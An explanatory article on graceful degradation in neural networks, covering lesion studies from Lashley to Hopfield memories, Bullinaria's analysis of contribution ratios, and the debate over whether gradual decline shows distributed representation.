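# Graceful degradation and the effects of different kinds of damage in neural networks

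## Networks, damage and the idea of graceful degradation

Graceful degradation is the gradual loss of performance in a system as damage to it increases. The term is often used for neural networks, which are computer models made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another, loosely like brain cells. A network that loses a few elements, or whose settings are disturbed, will often get slightly worse instead of failing outright. Brains often behave similarly. Ordinary computer programs mostly don't, because one faulty instruction can stop every process that depends on it.

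Since the 1980s, many researchers have taken this gradual decline as a clue to how networks store what they have learned. They reason that if small damage does only small harm, each item of knowledge must be spread over many elements. This inference matters in practice because researchers also damage networks on purpose to find out what the parts do. Deliberate damage to a trained network is called a lesion, a term from brain surgery. In work on modern systems such as large language models, the usual term is ablation, which means replacing part of a network's internal activity to see what that part contributes.

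### A network small enough to work by hand

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe a network that separates English words from non-words in a tiny set of three-letter strings. A smaller version with only four strings, wig, leg, weg and lig, is enough to introduce the field's terms. The network should output 1 for wig and leg, which are words, and 0 for the other two.

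The network is made of units. Each unit adds up the inputs it receives and passes on a number, its activation, which in this example is always 1 (on) or 0 (off). Four input units stand for the letters w, l, i and e; the final g is the same every time, so it doesn't need a unit. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies the sending unit's activation. Positive weights excite the receiving unit and negative ones inhibit it. Each receiving unit also has a bias, a constant added to the sum whatever the input. The unit turns on if the total is above zero and otherwise stays off.

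The obvious design, which connects the four letters directly to one output unit, cannot work. Let W, L, I and E be the four weights and b the bias. To accept wig and leg, the network needs W + I + b > 0 and L + E + b > 0, which add up to W + L + I + E + 2b > 0. To reject weg and lig, it needs W + E + b ≤ 0 and L + I + b ≤ 0, which add up to W + L + I + E + 2b ≤ 0. No weights and bias can satisfy both conditions. Each letter occurs in one word and one non-word, so the answer depends on the combination of letters and no single letter gives any information about it.

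Adding a hidden layer, a set of units between input and output, solves the problem. Two hidden units are enough. The first, the "wi" unit, has weights of 1 from w and i and a bias of −1.5, so it turns on only when both letters are present. The "le" unit has the same arrangement for l and e. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each hidden unit and a bias of −0.5.

| String | Total at "wi" unit | Total at "le" unit | Total at output unit | Output |
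|---|---|---|---|---|
| wig | 0.5 (on) | −1.5 (off) | 0.5 | 1, word |
| leg | −1.5 (off) | 0.5 (on) | 0.5 | 1, word |
| weg | −0.5 (off) | −0.5 (off) | −0.5 | 0, non-word |
| lig | −0.5 (off) | −0.5 (off) | −0.5 | 0, non-word |

These weights were worked out by hand. For larger networks, researchers use a training procedure that presents examples and changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the right ones. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, contrast this with a conventional memory, which keeps a copy of each item and looks it up. A network stores only connection strengths, which allow it to re-create a pattern of activation when given the right cue, so damaging the connections damages the memory itself.

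So far activation has run only from input to output, but many networks also have feedback connections. Suppose the letter units are also connected to one another, so that w and i excite each other, l and e excite each other, and the units in every other pair inhibit each other. If outside input turns w on briefly, w turns i on, and the two then keep each other on after the input has gone. A stable pattern that activation settles into is called an attractor. Attractors can repair small errors, because a nearly correct pattern will settle into the correct one, but they can also turn a slightly wrong pattern into a perfectly formed wrong answer.

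### Local, distributed and redundant codes

In a local representation, each item has its own dedicated unit or units. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. The little network uses a local representation in its hidden layer, where the "wi" unit turns on only for wig. Its input layer is distributed, because the w and i units together represent wig, and the w unit also helps represent weg.

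Redundancy means having spare parts that can do the same job, and both local and distributed codes can have it or lack it. If the network is given a second "wi" unit with the same weights and bias as the first, it will still accept wig when either copy is lost. The code is still local, since both copies serve one word, but it is now redundant. The input layer's code is distributed but not redundant. If the w unit is silenced, the "wi" unit can no longer reach its threshold when wig comes in, so the word is lost.

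People easily confuse these ideas, partly because large distributed networks tend to have plenty of redundancy too. The word "distributed" also causes confusion, because it can mean spread over part of a system rather than all of it. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain or a large network to have separate modules for very different things, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed codes inside each module. On that view, an injury that removes one ability and spares another is not evidence against distributed representation.

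### A claim about a curve

Graceful degradation describes the shape of a curve that plots a network's performance against the amount of damage. Damage might be measured as the share of units removed, and performance as the share of words the network gets right, usually averaged over many random lesions of the same size. The decline is graceful if each small increase in damage causes a small loss, but not if performance stays level and then drops sharply.

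Even the toy network shows why such a graph has to be read carefully. Intact, it classifies all four strings correctly. Without the "wi" unit it scores three. With both hidden units removed, it answers "non-word" to everything and still scores two, so the floor is two rather than zero. Removing only the output unit lowers the score more than removing only the "wi" unit, from four to two, because the output unit is a bottleneck.

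The horizontal axis has to measure damage to the network itself. This needs stating because researchers also use "graceful degradation" to mean an intact network's tolerance of poor input. McClelland and colleagues do so in their best-known example, a network that holds facts about 27 imaginary members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each gang member has his own unit, connected to units for his name, age, occupation and so forth. Under the heading "graceful degradation", they explain that a cue with an error in it will usually still activate the right person's unit most strongly.

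In *Connectionism and the Mind*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) tested how a network handles a wrong cue. They described George, one of the Jets, as being in his thirties, when he is in his twenties, but gave his gang, education and marital status correctly. The units for George and for Jim, who has identical properties, finished with the highest activation, 0.31. Al, who has different properties but also matched three of the four cues, finished at 0.30. The network therefore coped with the wrong cue, though narrowly, and did so with a local code. But George's name unit connects only to the unit for George himself, so if damage removed that unit, his name would retrieve nothing.

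### Rats, vision programs and the 1986 claim

The psychologist Karl Lashley found experimental evidence of graceful degradation decades before anyone used the term. In the early twentieth century, a popular theory held that a habit consists of fixed connections among a limited number of nerve cells. Lashley compared this arrangement to a telephone system and set out to find the connections. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, he first worked with Shepherd Franz, who destroyed selected parts of the brains of rats that Lashley had trained, and in 1917 the two reported little evidence that the habits had a particular location. Lashley then learned the surgery himself and ran a much larger series of experiments with many kinds of maze, which he published in 1929.

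Lashley (1930) summarised his findings in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*. Small lesions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, caused no symptoms or only passing ones. After larger lesions, rats lost habits in proportion to the extent of the injury and, within wide limits, regardless of its position. These results are known as the principles of equipotentiality (the location of the damage does not matter) and mass action (its size does). The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* notes that the effect of size was strongest in difficult mazes.

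Lashley saw two possible explanations for the finding. Cells with a special role in the habit might be scattered widely and evenly through the cortex, or there might be no such cells. He chose the second explanation, largely because rats' retention of habits formed after an injury also varied with the amount of working tissue they had left. The scattered-cells explanation persisted, though, and led to a good deal of later argument about artificial networks.

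People tend to forget that Lashley also compared kinds of damage. In many rats he made long cuts that severed the fibres between areas of the cortex, instead of removing tissue. These cuts rarely produced any symptoms he could detect unless they also destroyed a good deal of cortex. In the most capable animal he had ever studied, he had divided the cortex and the fibres beneath it along the length of each hemisphere. Losing connections evidently affected his rats very differently from losing tissue.

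Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed Lashley's 1929 data on the retention of habits, sorting the rats by both the size and the location of their lesions. Damage to the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, appeared to cause deficits that depended rather little on total lesion size. The smooth relation across all the animals had hidden this apparent effect of location. Thomas concluded that the data gave questionable support to both principles.

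The phrase "graceful degradation" came into the study of vision through work on symbolic programs, which build explicit descriptions of an image step by step. David Marr, who worked on computer vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it as one of four principles for designing such programs in *Early Processing of Visual Information*, a laboratory memo of December 1975 that appeared as a journal article the next year. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, restates the principle that when the data get worse, a system should, if it can, still produce "at least some of the answer". For example, a program that has only a rough two-dimensional description of a drawing should still be able to produce a rough three-dimensional one. Marr wanted continuity between one stage of processing and the next, not tolerance of broken parts, and the programs he had in mind did not resemble distributed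 networks.

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), the two-volume work that made neural networks respectable in psychology again, made damage to the system itself a prominent topic. Rumelhart and McClelland observed that performance deteriorates gradually as more neurons in a region of the brain die, with "no single critical point where performance breaks down", and cited Alzheimer's disease as an example. They contrasted this with serial computer programs, where losing one step can be catastrophic, and called gradual decline a natural characteristic of their own kind of model. The passage is short and relies mostly on an analogy with the brain. It also describes the brain as "highly redundant", so its explanation relies at least as much on spare neurons as on distributed codes.

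Hinton and colleagues report an actual experiment in their chapter of the same volume. They trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words, where each meaning was a random set of features. The network had 30 units for letters, 20 hidden units and 30 units for features of meaning, and every hidden unit took part in many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. They then removed single hidden units. In 10,000 tests with one unit missing, the network made 140 errors (1.4%), spread over several words. If each of the 20 hidden units had instead represented one word, removing a unit would have eliminated a whole word, or 5% of the vocabulary.

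In 83 of the 140 errors, the output was exactly the meaning of another word, because feedback among the feature units had pulled a slightly wrong pattern into the wrong attractor. Hinton and colleagues likened these errors to those in deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows some brain injuries, in which a person may see PEACH and say "apricot".

They also damaged the network by adding noise to every connection of the hidden units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. This doesn't show that noise is more harmful than removal, because the noise disturbed all of the layer's connections, while the other lesion removed only a twentieth of the layer. Hinton and colleagues were more interested in the recovery. When they retrained the noisy network on most of the words, it also improved on the few they had left out. They proposed this spontaneous recovery, rather than the gentle decline,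 as a "qualitative signature" of distributed representation.

### Two questions about damage

A gradual decline in performance is not good evidence that a network uses a distributed code. A network with a dedicated unit for each of a thousand words would also lose its vocabulary little by little as units were damaged, and redundancy can soften the decline in either type of network.

The second question is whether the kind of damage matters. An experimenter can remove units, sever a random share of the connections, add random numbers to the weights after training, shrink all the weights by a common factor, or add fresh noise to the activations at every step. Two of these methods might lower the overall score by the same amount but differ in their deficit profile, meaning which items or tasks the network loses and what kinds of error it makes. One might lower performance evenly, while another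 might cause a dissociation, harming one class of items much more than the rest. If so, a researcher who tries only one kind of damage could attribute a result to the network when it is due to the kind of damage used.

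## Why performance usually falls gradually

Neural networks degrade gracefully mainly because each unit responds to the total of its inputs, and a total with many small parts barely changes when one part is lost. This effect is weaker in small networks and disappears in some networks with feedback.

### Sums and thresholds

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), the computer scientist John Bullinaria describes the mechanism for networks with one hidden layer. He writes c_ij for the contribution of hidden unit j to output unit i, which is the weight between them multiplied by the activation of unit j. The bias also counts as a contribution. The output unit adds up its contributions and, unlike the on-off units of the toy network, passes the total through an S-shaped function that turns any number into an activation between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a total of 2.2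 gives 0.9, and a total of −2.2 gives 0.1.

Suppose an output counts as correct when its activation is above 0.9 for a target of 1, or below 0.1 for a target of 0. An output that should be on can lose much of its total input without causing an error, as long as the total stays above 2.2.

Bullinaria measures the importance of a single contribution by its ratio to the total:

C = c_ij / Σ_k c_ik

The sum in the denominator runs over every contribution to output unit i. If the network loses hidden unit j, the total S becomes S(1 − C), where C is the ratio for unit j. Losing a unit with a ratio of 0.01 therefore removes 1% of the total. A ratio of 1 reduces the total to zero, and a ratio above 1 changes its sign.

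The toy network that recognises wig and leg has a ratio of this damaging kind. When the input is wig, the "wi" unit contributes 1 and the bias contributes −0.5, so the total is 0.5 and the unit's ratio is 2. Without that unit, the total is −0.5 and the network no longer recognises the word. Ratios can exceed 1 because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel.

An output unit that receives 100 contributions of 0.1 each has a total of 10, and every ratio is 0.01. Losing one contribution lowers the total to 9.9, which hardly changes the activation because the S-shaped function is almost flat there. The output becomes wrong only with the 79th loss, when the total drops to 2.1. Contributions in a trained network vary in size and sign, so losing some units does more harm than losing others. But if no ratio is above 0.05, no loss of 15 units can bring a total of 10 down to 2.2.

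Since errors depend on where a unit's total input lies relative to a threshold, a network can also make up for lost connections by strengthening the others. In *Neural network modeling of memory deterioration in Alzheimer's disease*, Horn, Ruppin and colleagues (1993) deleted connections from a model memory and then multiplied all the remaining weights by a common factor, which kept each unit's average input at its old level. This greatly delayed the loss of memory.

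### Networks that are too small

Bullinaria trained networks with 10 input units, 10 output units and different numbers of hidden units to find out how large a network has to be before its ratios become small. The training set had 200 regular items, whose correct output was a rearranged copy of the input, and 20 irregular items with random outputs. Half the items of each type appeared 20 times as often as the other half.

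He then compared 10,000 contribution ratios from a network with 30 hidden units to 10,000 from a network with 100, all for the frequent regular items. Very few ratios were above 1 in the larger network, but in the smaller one many contributions were much larger than the total they belonged to, so removing one could change the output drastically. The networks had learned these items best, so 30 hidden units were too few even in the most favourable case.

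Large ratios became rarer as Bullinaria added hidden units, but he needed more units than he expected. He concluded that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for its task before single units stop mattering. A network can therefore learn a task perfectly and still have far too few units to degrade gracefully.

A network with small ratios can still use a local code, as it would if it had many redundant copies of the "wi" unit. Bullinaria describes a network with small ratios as distributed.

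In networks below the necessary size, damage produces what Bullinaria calls small-scale artefacts. Each hidden unit has so much influence that it acts as a small module, and removing it makes the items that depend on it fail together. The result can look like a meaningful dissociation, but its direction depends on which units the experimenter happened to remove.

This matters because neuropsychologists have long relied on double dissociations, in which one patient does much worse on task A than on task B and another patient shows the opposite pattern. The traditional explanation is that the two tasks depend on separate brain modules, but small networks without such modules can also produce convincing double dissociations. Bullinaria cites as classic examples the models in Wood's 1978 paper *Variations on a Theme of Lashley* and Sartori's 1988 work. In a study published in 1995, Bullinaria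 and Nick Chater enlarged their own networks and found that the apparent double dissociations became single ones, with the same type of item always more vulnerable.

### Margins and the order of loss

As damage increases, a network keeps responding correctly for longest to the items with the largest margins. A margin is the distance between an output's total and the threshold for a correct response. Margins differ because all items share the same weights, so training on one item changes the totals for others.

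Bullinaria demonstrated this in a network that learned to pronounce written words. He gave a partly trained version extra practice on other words and measured how its error on "tint" changed. Practice on "dint" reduced the error because the two words have the same vowel sound, while practice on "pint", which has a long i, increased it. "Comb" had little effect because it has almost nothing in common with "tint". The invented word "wint" had no effect because the network already pronounced it almost perfectly, and a tiny error produces only tiny changes to the weights.

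Over a whole training set, such effects favour regular items, because the weight changes they require reinforce one another, while those required by irregular items tend to conflict with the rest. Frequent items also have an advantage because the network is trained on them more often. Regular and frequent items therefore pass the threshold early and are well beyond it by the end of training.

When Bullinaria removed more and more connections from his network with 100 hidden units, the totals drifted back towards zero. The items nearest the threshold crossed it first, so damage roughly reversed the order of learning. Irregular items failed before regular ones of the same frequency, and rare items failed before frequent ones of the same regularity. He and Chater had found much the same order with several other kinds of damage.

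Margins also help explain the type of error a damaged network makes. In a damaged reading network, the nearest alternative to an irregular pronunciation is usually the regular one, so a typical mistake would be to rhyme "pint" with "mint". People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury, make the same kind of mistake.

Frequency and regularity can have opposite effects. In 1993 Marchman trained a network on English past tenses and concluded that damage harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones, which seems to contradict Bullinaria's results. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and Bullinaria argues convincingly that this difference in frequency explains her result. In his own network, presenting irregular items 20 times as often as regular ones was enough for them to overtake the regular ones during learning.

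However, damage only approximately reverses learning. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria points out that frequent irregular items survived light damage better than rare regular ones but did worse under heavier damage. Testing only one level of damage could therefore have made either type of item seem more robust.

### How averaging smooths the curve

A single output that an experimenter scores as right or wrong fails all at once, when its total crosses the threshold. Performance falls gradually only when many such outputs fail at different times.

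Suppose that random damage shrinks every total in proportion to the share of contributions it removes, which is roughly what happens in a large network. With a threshold of 2.2, an output with an initial total of S fails once the share removed exceeds 1 − 2.2/S. Four outputs with different totals would fail at these points:

| Initial total | Share of contributions removed before failure |
|---|---|
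| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 10 | 78% |

The score for this group drops from 100% to zero in four steps of 25 points. With 400 outputs and a similar spread of totals, the steps would be too small to see. Bullinaria says his own damage curves were smooth partly because they averaged over many output units and training items, and partly because there were so many hidden units that losing any one of them changed the totals only slightly.

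Averaging over random lesions smooths the curve further, sometimes misleadingly. If 100 networks each failed completely at some level of damage, and those levels were spread evenly between 20% and 80%, average performance would decline in a straight line over that range, although no individual network declined gradually. Researchers can guard against this by plotting individual runs alongside the average.

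Making a network larger doesn't guarantee a smoother curve, either. In the earlier example, the output had 100 contributions of 0.1. If each has a 78% chance of being removed, the remaining total averages 2.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.41, so the amount of damage needed to make the output fail can vary somewhat. With 10,000 contributions of 0.001, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only about 0.04. The point at which the larger network fails is therefore almost exactly predictable, and if all its items had the same margin, it would lose nearly all of them together.

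Gradual decline therefore requires a spread of margins as well as small contributions. Items in natural training sets usually have different margins because some are more frequent or more regular than others. A memory that stores random patterns equally strongly lacks this spread.

### Sudden collapse in a Hopfield network

The physicist John Hopfield proposed a memory of this kind in 1982. In a Hopfield network every unit connects to every other unit, and each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1). A memory is a pattern of these values across the whole network. For N units and p patterns, the weight between units i and j is

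w_ij = (1/N) Σ_m x_i(m) x_j(m)

where x_i(m) is the value of unit i in pattern m, and the sum runs over all p patterns. Every pattern leaves a trace in every weight, so it would be hard to design a more distributed memory. To recall a pattern, the network starts from an incomplete or damaged version and updates its units until they settle, ideally into an attractor close to the original.

When the network is in one of its stored patterns, each unit receives a signal of strength 1 that pushes it towards its correct value, plus interference from the other patterns, known as crosstalk. Crosstalk is effectively random, with a standard deviation of about √α, where α = p/N is the load, or the number of patterns per unit. A unit takes the wrong value when the crosstalk opposes the signal and is stronger than it.

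Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how well such a memory performs as the load increases, for networks so large that chance differences between them disappear. At a load of 0.10, they calculated that only about 0.1% of units have the wrong value after recall. Just below a load of 0.138, the share is still only about 1.5%. Above 0.138, the stable states that resemble the stored patterns vanish, and the share of wrong units jumps to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, calls this loss "catastrophic" because it affects all the memories together, and attributes it to the network's abundant feedback and strong nonlinearity.

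Feedback makes the errors multiply. If a network at the critical load starts exactly in a stored pattern, about 0.4% of its units receive enough crosstalk to flip to the wrong value. Their wrong signals weaken the correct signal reaching the other units and strengthen the crosstalk, so more units flip. Just below the critical load, this process stops with 1.5% of the units wrong. By then, according to the equations of Amit and colleagues, the variance of the crosstalk has grown to about one and a half times its initial value. With slightly more patterns, units keep flipping until the network's state no longer bears any resemblance to the memory.

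Cutting connections has a similar effect to adding patterns. *Neural networks with nonlinear synapses and a static noise* (Sompolinsky, 1986) extended the theory to networks whose connections decay at random, treating the decay as fixed noise. Sompolinsky's 1988 article gives the size of this noise for a network that keeps a random fraction c of its connections. On average, each weight shrinks to c times its old value, and the cutting adds random variation with a standard deviation of √(pc(1 − c))/N.

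Adding this noise to the remaining crosstalk shows why the damage matters. The signal to each unit falls from 1 to c, but the standard deviation of the total interference falls only from √α to √(αc). If half the connections go, the signal falls by 50% and the interference by only 29%. The ratio between them is the same as in an undamaged network with a load of α/c. As a rough estimate, then, the memory should collapse when α/c reaches 0.138. A network of 1,000 units would reach that point as follows:

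| Patterns stored | Initial load | Share of connections cut at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 28% |
| 130 | 0.13 | 6% |

The estimate is probably a little pessimistic for heavy damage. According to *Reducing a cortical network to a Potts model yields storage capacity estimates* (2017), the number of patterns a Hopfield network can hold per remaining connection rises from about 0.14 when fully connected to about 0.4 when very few connections remain, provided that cuts remove both directions of a link. Still, a network that stores more patterns can fail after losing a share of its connections that would not harm a network with identical units and fewer patterns.

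### Capacity can fall gradually while recall collapses

Some researchers have nevertheless described damage to these networks as graceful. Biswas and Venkatesh (1990), in *The Devil and the Network*, set out to test what they call a "folk theorem", that damage to components doesn't much affect a neural network's computation. They imagined a devil who cuts connections at random, and calculated how many patterns the network could still store. If a fraction s of the connections survives in a network of n units, the number of patterns it can hold with no errors at all is about

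sn / (2 ln(sn²))

For 1,000 units, this gives a capacity of about 36 patterns with every connection in place and 19 with half of them. Capacity declines smoothly as connections are lost. Biswas and Venkatesh found catastrophic failure only when each unit keeps fewer than roughly ln n connections, which is about seven here.

Their result is consistent with sudden collapse, because capacity and recall are different measurements. Capacity is the largest number of patterns a damaged network could hold, and recall is how well it retrieves the patterns it already has. As connections are lost, capacity declines smoothly, but recall may stay almost perfect until capacity drops below the number of stored patterns. Only recall describes what happens to a patient or a trained model, which has a fixed set of memories when the damage occurs.

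Turvey, Hunt and colleagues (2002), in *Non-Random Weight Dilution in High Performance Associative Memories*, measured recall directly by cutting connections and counting how many stored patterns remained stable. Their networks of 100 units stored 50 patterns, a load of 0.5, which is possible with better learning rules than Hopfield's. The networks could lose around 50–60% of their connections without a serious decline in recall, and they tolerated more cuts when the weakest connections were removed first than when the cuts were random. Once recall began to fail, however, it declined very quickly.

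Turvey and colleagues contrast this with Sompolinsky's 1986 result, which they describe once as a linear fall in capacity and elsewhere as a linear decline in the stability of patterns. If the linear fall was in capacity, the conflict is smaller than Turvey and colleagues suggest.

### What softens the collapse

Recall in a network with feedback doesn't always collapse suddenly. According to *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation* (Hertz, Krogh and Palmer, 1991), removing a fixed share of the connections from a large Hopfield network generally changes the numerical values but leaves the sudden collapse in place. Recall fades continuously, however, if each unit keeps very few connections, at most on the order of log N in a network of N units, and the two directions of each link are cut independently. It reaches zero when the number of stored patterns is 2/π, or about 0.64, times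 the number of connections each unit keeps. In the book's equations, the difference arises because crosstalk between patterns grows as recall gets worse in the fully connected network but not in the very sparse one.

Adding a gating mechanism to the standard associative memory network can also prevent sudden failure. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) reports that the gated network's recall remains useful well beyond the usual critical load, though below that load it is slightly less accurate than the standard network's.

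Even in an ordinary Hopfield network, the shape of the performance curve depends on when the experimenter measures recall. An overloaded network may move towards the right memory for a while before drifting away, and a test that waits for the network to settle would miss this. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) therefore records the closest match at any time during recall. Above the critical load, this best match improves smoothly as the starting cue gets better.

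The structure of the memories also affects how performance falls. *Effect of synapse dilution on the memory retrieval in structured attractor neural networks* (Brunel, 1993) studied a network in which one group of units represented an item's category and the others represented its remaining details. As Brunel destroyed connections, the network went through two transitions. It first lost the ability to recognise individual items while still recognising their categories, and after more damage it recognised nothing. He compared the first stage to prosopagnosia, in which people with brain injuries can see that something is a face but can't tell whose it is. This intermediate stage did not appear in fully connected networks without a separate category group.

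## Whether gradual decline shows a distributed representation

The argument from gradual decline to distributed representation is that losing a unit dedicated to one word would erase that word and spare the rest, whereas losing a unit shared by many words would weaken them slightly and erase none. Damage to brains and trained networks usually causes slight, general weakening, so their representations are probably distributed.

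*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of neural network models, lists two observations offered as evidence for this argument before attacking it. Performance usually falls roughly in proportion to the extent of brain damage, and damage to the temporal cortex, where memory traces are supposedly stored, doesn't selectively remove particular facts. The second observation supports the argument far more strongly than the first, as a small calculation shows.

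### Three codes under the same damage

Suppose a network stores 1,000 words, and an experimenter removes each unit independently with probability q. The number of words that survive depends on how the network stores them.

In a single-unit code, each word has one dedicated unit and is lost if that unit is destroyed. If a fraction q of the units is destroyed, average accuracy is 1 − q, so it falls in a straight line as damage increases. Each word disappears all at once, but different words disappear at different levels of damage.

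A duplicate code gives each word r dedicated units, any one of which is enough. A word is lost only when all r of its units are gone, so removing a random fraction q of all units leaves an average accuracy of 1 − q^r. With ten units per word and half of all units removed, average accuracy is still 99.9%.

In a shared code, each word uses 100 units from a common pool of 1,000, and the average unit is used by 100 words. A word's units all contribute equally, and the network produces the word as long as more than half of them still work. When q is 0.4, a word has 60 working units on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so few words have 50 or fewer. When q is 0.6, the average is 40, and few words have more than 50.

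| Share of units removed | Single-unit code | Duplicate code (10 copies) | Shared code (100 units, threshold of half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 99.99% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 46% |
| 60% | 40% | 99.4% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 89% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | under 0.1% |

The local code with no spare parts has the most gradual decline, and the distributed code has the most abrupt one.

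The shared code's curve doesn't depend on the sharing. If each word had 100 units of its own (100,000 units in all) and the same threshold of half, a given word would be just as likely to survive, because its survival depends only on how many of its units are left. The last column of the table therefore describes a local code just as well as a distributed one.

The shared code can also produce the same straight line as the single-unit code if its words have different margins, as they usually do in trained networks. Suppose the number of working units a word requires varies evenly from 1 to 100. If 60 of each word's 100 units are working, the network still gets 60% of the words right, because that is the share of words that require 60 units or fewer. Average accuracy then equals the average share of units still working, which is 1 − q.

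A bottleneck produces the same straight line on average. If every word depends on the same output unit and nothing else is fragile, a damaged network knows all of its words with probability 1 − q and none of them otherwise.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "distributed", which has several meanings. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes how the philosopher Tim van Gelder separated them in 1991. A representation is extended if it uses many units for each item, and superposed if different items use the same units. Van Gelder argued that superposition should define a distributed representation, but resistance to damage comes from extension. A word represented by 100 units that no other word uses is extended but not superposed. It would still resist damage, so resistance to damage is not evidence that words share units.

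### Lesions in a memory with shared connections

In *Variations on a Theme by Lashley* (1978), Wood damaged a model of memory, developed by James Anderson and colleagues, that was already known to use a distributed code. Every association it learned left a trace across the same set of connections. Some lesions lowered performance in line with their size, as in Lashley's rats. Others harmed one association much more than another, as if each were stored in its own location.

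A small example shows how one memory can give both results. In the simplest version of such a model, a cue is a list of numbers, one for each input unit. The strength with which it retrieves its partner is the sum of the squares of those numbers over the units that still work. Take two cues in a network with eight input units:

| Input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
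| Cue A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both cues have a strength of 8. Removing any one of units 2 to 5 reduces each cue's strength by one eighth. Removing unit 1 halves the strength of cue A and leaves cue B unchanged, while removing unit 8 does the reverse. An experimenter who tried only units 1 and 8 would find a perfect double dissociation, even though the cues share four of their five active units.

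Animal experiments had produced the same mix of results. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley reported an all-or-nothing relation between some brain areas and the capacity to perform a task, but a graded relation for other functions. Lashley's name is now associated only with the graded relation.

Dean responded to Wood's simulation in 1980 with a comment titled *Recapitulation of a Theme by Lashley?*. The simulation is open to the objection that its selective losses are small-scale artefacts of the kind Bullinaria described. In the example above, a single number accounts for half of each cue's strength, which wouldn't happen if the cues were spread evenly over a thousand units. But although a large distributed memory may be free of selective losses, gradual decline still doesn't show that a memory is distributed, because a large local memory with enough spare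 units for each item is also free of them.

Some disagreement remains over whether a dissociation requires any specialised parts. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater challenges the inference from a dissociation to separate modules with a case in which the mechanisms for two tasks overlap almost completely. The eight-unit memory is consistent with both views, because the two cues share much of their mechanism but the dissociation comes from the units they don't share.

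### An objection about implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected the argument from damage for a more general reason. They defended what they called classical models of the mind, in which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, roughly as in a computer program. They distinguished the cognitive level, where states represent things in the world, from the implementation level, the physical machinery underneath. They argued that resistance to damage is so obviously a matter of implementation that it should hardly come up in a discussion of cognition.

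Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading an item over many units protects it only if the units are in different places. If a distributed network runs on a single computer chip, breaking the chip can destroy every item. They add that a classical memory can also be spread out, as long as the contents of its registers, the slots in which a computer stores symbols, extend over physical space. They suggest optical or chemical storage, or registers built from neural networks, and note that the magnetic "ferrite core" memories of older computers already had this property.

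The point about location matters less for artificial networks than for brains, because the experimenter removes units from the model, not the hardware. The point about registers applies to both. A system can spread each item across many parts without different items sharing any, as the code with 100 private units per word does.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied in defence of neural networks, accepting that they are a theory of implementation but denying that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. In their view, distributed codes tolerate damage because similar items have similar patterns, not because the codes are physically spread out. Even when the original item can't be recovered, the network will select a related one, such as "apricot" for PEACH. They argued that if the patterns are arbitrary, even partial damage causes a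 catastrophic loss.

A network with six units might represent peach as 111100, apricot as 111010 and hammer as 000011. If damage sets the fourth unit to 0, the pattern for peach becomes 111000, which differs from the original patterns for peach and apricot in one place each and from the pattern for hammer in five. Any mistake is therefore likely to be "apricot". If the patterns were arbitrary, the damaged pattern for peach could just as easily be closest to hammer.

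Chater and Oaksford are right that this benefit differs from survival. It makes errors milder, which doesn't show in a curve of right and wrong answers. But they go too far in treating arbitrary codes as fragile. An arbitrary code fails catastrophically only when it needs nearly all its parts. The duplicate code uses arbitrary units and still keeps 99.9% of its words after losing half its units.

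They also complained that Fodor and Pylyshyn had shown only that a classical system could tolerate damage in principle. If there were an obvious way to build a classical system with all the attractions of a neural network, they wrote, people would already be running Prolog, a logic-based programming language, on it. This is a fair challenge to a theory that has to explain speed, pattern recognition and tolerance of damage together. It is weaker if the theory only has to explain tolerance of damage, since computer engineers routinely protect ordinary files by keeping copies on several disks.

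### Local codes with spare units

Psychologists who favour local codes have argued more directly for duplicates. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto*, argued that fully distributed models had become dominant partly because their supporters misunderstood localist models. A localist model contains local representations of the items it is about, but it may also contain distributed representations, just as the toy network has a distributed input layer and a local hidden layer.

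Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, restates the definition more exactly. For every familiar item of a given type, such as a face a person knows, at least one unit must respond most strongly to that item. This definition allows any number of copies of a unit. Page points out that copies would prevent what the psychologist Max Coltheart calls "graceless degradation", the complete loss of a familiar face when a single unit dies.

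This answers the original argument, but a theory that allows any number of copies can fit almost any damage curve, so a good fit does little to support it. A good fit is also weak evidence for a distributed code, because its curve changes with the choice of margins.

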